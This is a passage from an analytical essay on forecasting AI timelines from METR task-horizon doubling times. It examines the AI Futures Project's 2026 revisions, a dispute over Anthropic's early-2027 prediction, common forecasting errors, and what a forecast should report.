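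It makes more sense to put weights on hypotheses about the future. With a doubling time of 3.5 months during the fast pace and seven months after it, Opus 4.5's trend reaches one work year in May 2028 if the fast pace lasts, in October 2029 if it stops at the end of 2026, and in November 2030 if it had already stopped when Opus 4.5 came out. If a forecaster gives these cases 45%, 45% and 10%, the average date is April 2029, when none of the three trends reaches the target, and the median is October 2029. Moving ten percentage points from the second case to the first shifts the average by less than two months but moves the median to May 2028.

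Measurement error would blur each date and make the jump less abrupt. Still, a reader who saw only the two medians would think the forecaster had learned something dramatic. The three dates and their weights show how little had changed, and readers who disagree with the weights can use their own.

### The AI Futures revision of April 2026

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* brought two forecasters' median dates for an Automated Coder forward by about a year and a half. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the project, moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had previously estimated the current doubling time at 5.5 months, which Kokotajlo shortened to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also lowered the 80% horizon he thinks an Automated Coder needs from three years to one.

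A rough calculation shows how much the doubling time contributed to each change in forecast. If each doubling takes r times as long as the last, the total wait is proportional to the length of the next doubling, for any r. Cutting that length from 5.5 months to 4 therefore shortens the wait by 27%. Kokotajlo's wait was about 48 months from the end of 2025, so the new doubling time accounts for about 13 of the roughly 17 months by which his forecast changed. Lifland's smaller cut shortens a wait of about 73 months by 18%, which accounts for about 13 of roughly 20 months. These figures are uncertain by several months because the project gave the medians only as "late", "mid" or "early" in a year. The calculation also ignores AI speeding up research, which the project's model includes.

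Lowering the target from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings, which brings the forecast date forward by about six months if each doubling takes four months. The effect is smaller in a model with superexponential growth, because the doublings removed are the last and shortest ones. Starting from an 80% horizon of one hour, with r at 0.92, the lower target brings the date forward by only two and a half months. Lifland's date moved at least as far as Kokotajlo's, even though Lifland did not lower the target.

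Not all of the 13-month shift reflects faster progress by new models. The project gives three reasons for its shorter doubling time: new models, including Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, had continued the fast trend since 2024; the project had analysed the existing data further; and METR had changed its task set. The change of task set alone had cut METR's estimate for models since 2023 from 165 days to 131 (5.4 months to 4.3), which is close to the project's own revision. The update doesn't separate the effects of the three, so much of the shift could come from measuring the same models again.

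Opus 4.6 may also have influenced the date twice. Kokotajlo lowered his target because the model impressed him, and the new data used to revise the doubling time included its very uncertain horizon. He may have been judging the model's usefulness more than its measured horizon, but a reader can't tell how much the evidence for the two changes overlaps.

### Revisions that owed less to the doubling time

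The forecast that Kokotajlo and Lifland revised in April came from the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025). That model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model did, in significant part because it assumed AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated. The switch to the new model therefore moved the dates at least twice as far as all the changes in the April revision combined.

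By August, the group relied less on horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains that nobody knows which horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon is enough. The group added two other methods, one based on the revenue of AI companies and one on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The uplift method assumes that the gain (uplift minus one) grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median inputs were a current uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months for the gain. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028 for the Automated Coder.

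The date this method gives depends less on the target. Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32, the value in the group's full model, delays it by less than four months. But the date depends heavily on today's uplift, which is hard to measure. Kokotajlo's estimate is 2. A METR experiment found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was biased downward, while a survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 would delay the date by a year.

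The combined forecasts for an Automated Coder had very wide ranges:

| Forecaster, August 2026 | 10% chance by | Median | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, and this made him slightly more confident. The agreement is weak evidence, because the same person chose the inputs for all three. The authors acknowledge that they may have favoured values that confirmed their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing.

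The revision of 10 November was larger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AIs doing its research than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Lifland's previous median was about 2030. Their largest source was METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which they calculated that AI was speeding up progress there by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt had also expected a smaller speed-up in 2026, of 1.15 to 1.3 times.

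| Method in the November update | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research taste (its judgement about which experiments to run) | July or September 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of how much AI helps them | mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extending the gain in research speed per point of the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
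| The group's full model, keeping only simulated futures with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

A new horizon trend did not drive this revision, because none of the simple methods extrapolates a task horizon and METR published its 3.6-month doubling time ten days after the update. Naam criticises the group's recent updates along with other forecasts built on METR's chart, but his evidence about horizons on real work does not bear directly on these dates. Doubts about METR's assessment of one company would weaken them more.

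The February 2027 date is especially fragile. The group ran its model with many combinations of assumptions and kept those that matched METR's estimate. Under Kokotajlo's assumptions, fewer than one run in 25 would have qualified, so the forecast comes from combinations that he had considered unlikely three months earlier. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the dates became later. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50% and warns that small changes in acceleration can shift such dates considerably. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who complains that METR's redacted report "is missing too much", and reports that Cotra, of METR, also wants far more concrete evidence.

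### The dispute over Anthropic's early-2027 forecast

Anthropic had predicted extremely capable AI by early 2027. One analyst doubted this, and in a 2025 online exchange a critic objected that the analyst's doubts relied on a doubling time of about seven months, when recent evidence supported 3.45 months.

The critic's main evidence was the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems from OpenAI and Google had reached the gold-medal standard. Contestants have an average of 90 minutes for each of six problems, and gold required the equivalent of five correct solutions. The critic reasoned that a model with an 80% horizon above 90 minutes would win gold at least half the time. OpenAI's staff expected to release a model of that ability around the end of 2025. With a doubling time of 3.45 months, the 80% horizon would reach 98 minutes that December.

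A gold medal is weak evidence for such a precise horizon. If a model solves each problem independently with 80% probability, it has a 66% chance of solving at least five. At 70% per problem, the chance is still 42%. On a logistic curve with a slope of 1, a model that solves 70% of 90-minute tasks has an 80% horizon of only about 52 minutes. Two gold medals strengthen the case somewhat, but competition mathematics also differs from METR's software tasks.

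The analyst replied that he expected a doubling time of about 5.5 months over the next year or two, and thought a somewhat shorter one quite likely. But to match Anthropic's prediction, horizons would need to double in less than a month, even before AI had doubled the speed of research. The next table extends Opus 4.5's 50% horizon to the end of March 2027 under each assumption.

| Doubling time | Horizon at the end of March 2027 |
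|---|---|
| 7 months | 26 hours |
| 5.5 months | 41 hours |
| 3.45 months | 137 hours |
| 1 month | nearly 200 work years |

METR's later estimate of 3.6 months is much closer to the critic's figure than to seven months. But even the critic's figure gives a task horizon of less than one work month by the date in dispute. Arguing about the slope could not settle whether Anthropic's forecast was plausible, because the forecast needed growth several times faster than either side had measured. Calculating the doubling time the forecast required would have made this clear at the start.

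### Common mistakes and how to spot them

Forecasters sometimes quote the confidence interval from one window as if it covered all the uncertainty. METR's interval for models since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which puts a one-work-year horizon between May 2028 and September 2029. The central dates from METR's other two windows, December 2027 and July 2030, fall outside that range. ErnestScribbler's conclusion that the doubling time is robust can be misread in a similar way, because he varied only the treatment of human times. The changes he found were all under 10%. At 130.8 days per doubling, even a 10% change would move the one-work-year date by less than four months, while changing the window can move it by two and a half years.

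A forecast can also count AI's help with research twice. Suppose horizons double every 110 days while AI already makes research 1.2 times as fast. Without that help, they would double every 132 days. If the speed-up rises to 1.7, the new doubling time is 132/1.7, or 78 days. A forecaster who divides the measured 110 days by 1.7 gets 65 days, and over eight doublings the forecast date comes out more than three months too early. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports an error of this kind in AI Futures' own model, which had treated the current pace as if humans alone had produced it and then added the effect of automation. Running a model over months that METR has already measured exposes the error, because the predicted growth is too fast. In this example, the faulty method would give a current doubling time of 92 days instead of 110.

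Some forecasters count the fall in the doubling time from seven months to four twice, using four months as the new pace and also treating the fall as evidence that later doublings will keep getting shorter. Starting from Opus 4.5 with a four-month doubling time, assuming that each doubling takes 0.92 times as long as the one before (r = 0.92) brings the date of a one-year task horizon forward by almost nine months. That assumption needs evidence of continuing acceleration, since a single break in 2024 would explain the fall equally well.

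Comparing horizons measured on different task sets can make growth look faster than it was on either set. From o3 to Opus 4.5, horizons doubled every 137 days on METR's original tasks and every 158 days on the enlarged set. Combining o3's horizon of 94 minutes on the original tasks with Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes on the enlarged set gives a doubling time of 126 days. A doubling time shorter than those from both sets is a clear sign of this error. Here, it would move the forecast date for a one-work-year horizon nine months earlier than the enlarged set's doubling time would.

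When a forecaster changes both the target and the doubling time, the separate effects don't add up to the total. For example, Kokotajlo made both changes. Starting from an 80% horizon of one hour, with a doubling time that stays constant within each forecast, cutting the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 brings the date forward 19 months, and lowering the target from three years to one brings it forward nine. Together they bring it forward 25 months, not 28, because the doublings removed by the lower target would have taken less time at the faster pace. A forecaster can avoid this confusion by publishing the date after each change alone as well as after both.

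A forecast date can depend as much on the starting point as on the doubling time. In a note for METR, Kwa stands by a long-run doubling time of six to seven months and a horizon of one work month in 2030. With the same doubling time, starting from Opus 4.5 gives 2028 instead. Readers therefore need to know the starting point to tell whether two forecasters disagree about future growth.

### What a forecast should report

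- The milestone and the target horizon, with the success rate and the number of working hours in a month or year.
- The starting model or fitted line, its horizon and confidence interval, and the task set.
- The fitting window, the number of models in it, and the doubling time with its interval.
- Any later change in the doubling time, and whether the measured trend already includes AI's help with research.
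- The crossing date under each hypothesis about how long fast growth lasts, with the weights if the forecaster combines them.
- Any conditions, such as the assumption that companies and governments do not deliberately slow development.
- For a revised forecast, the date after each change alone and after all of them together.
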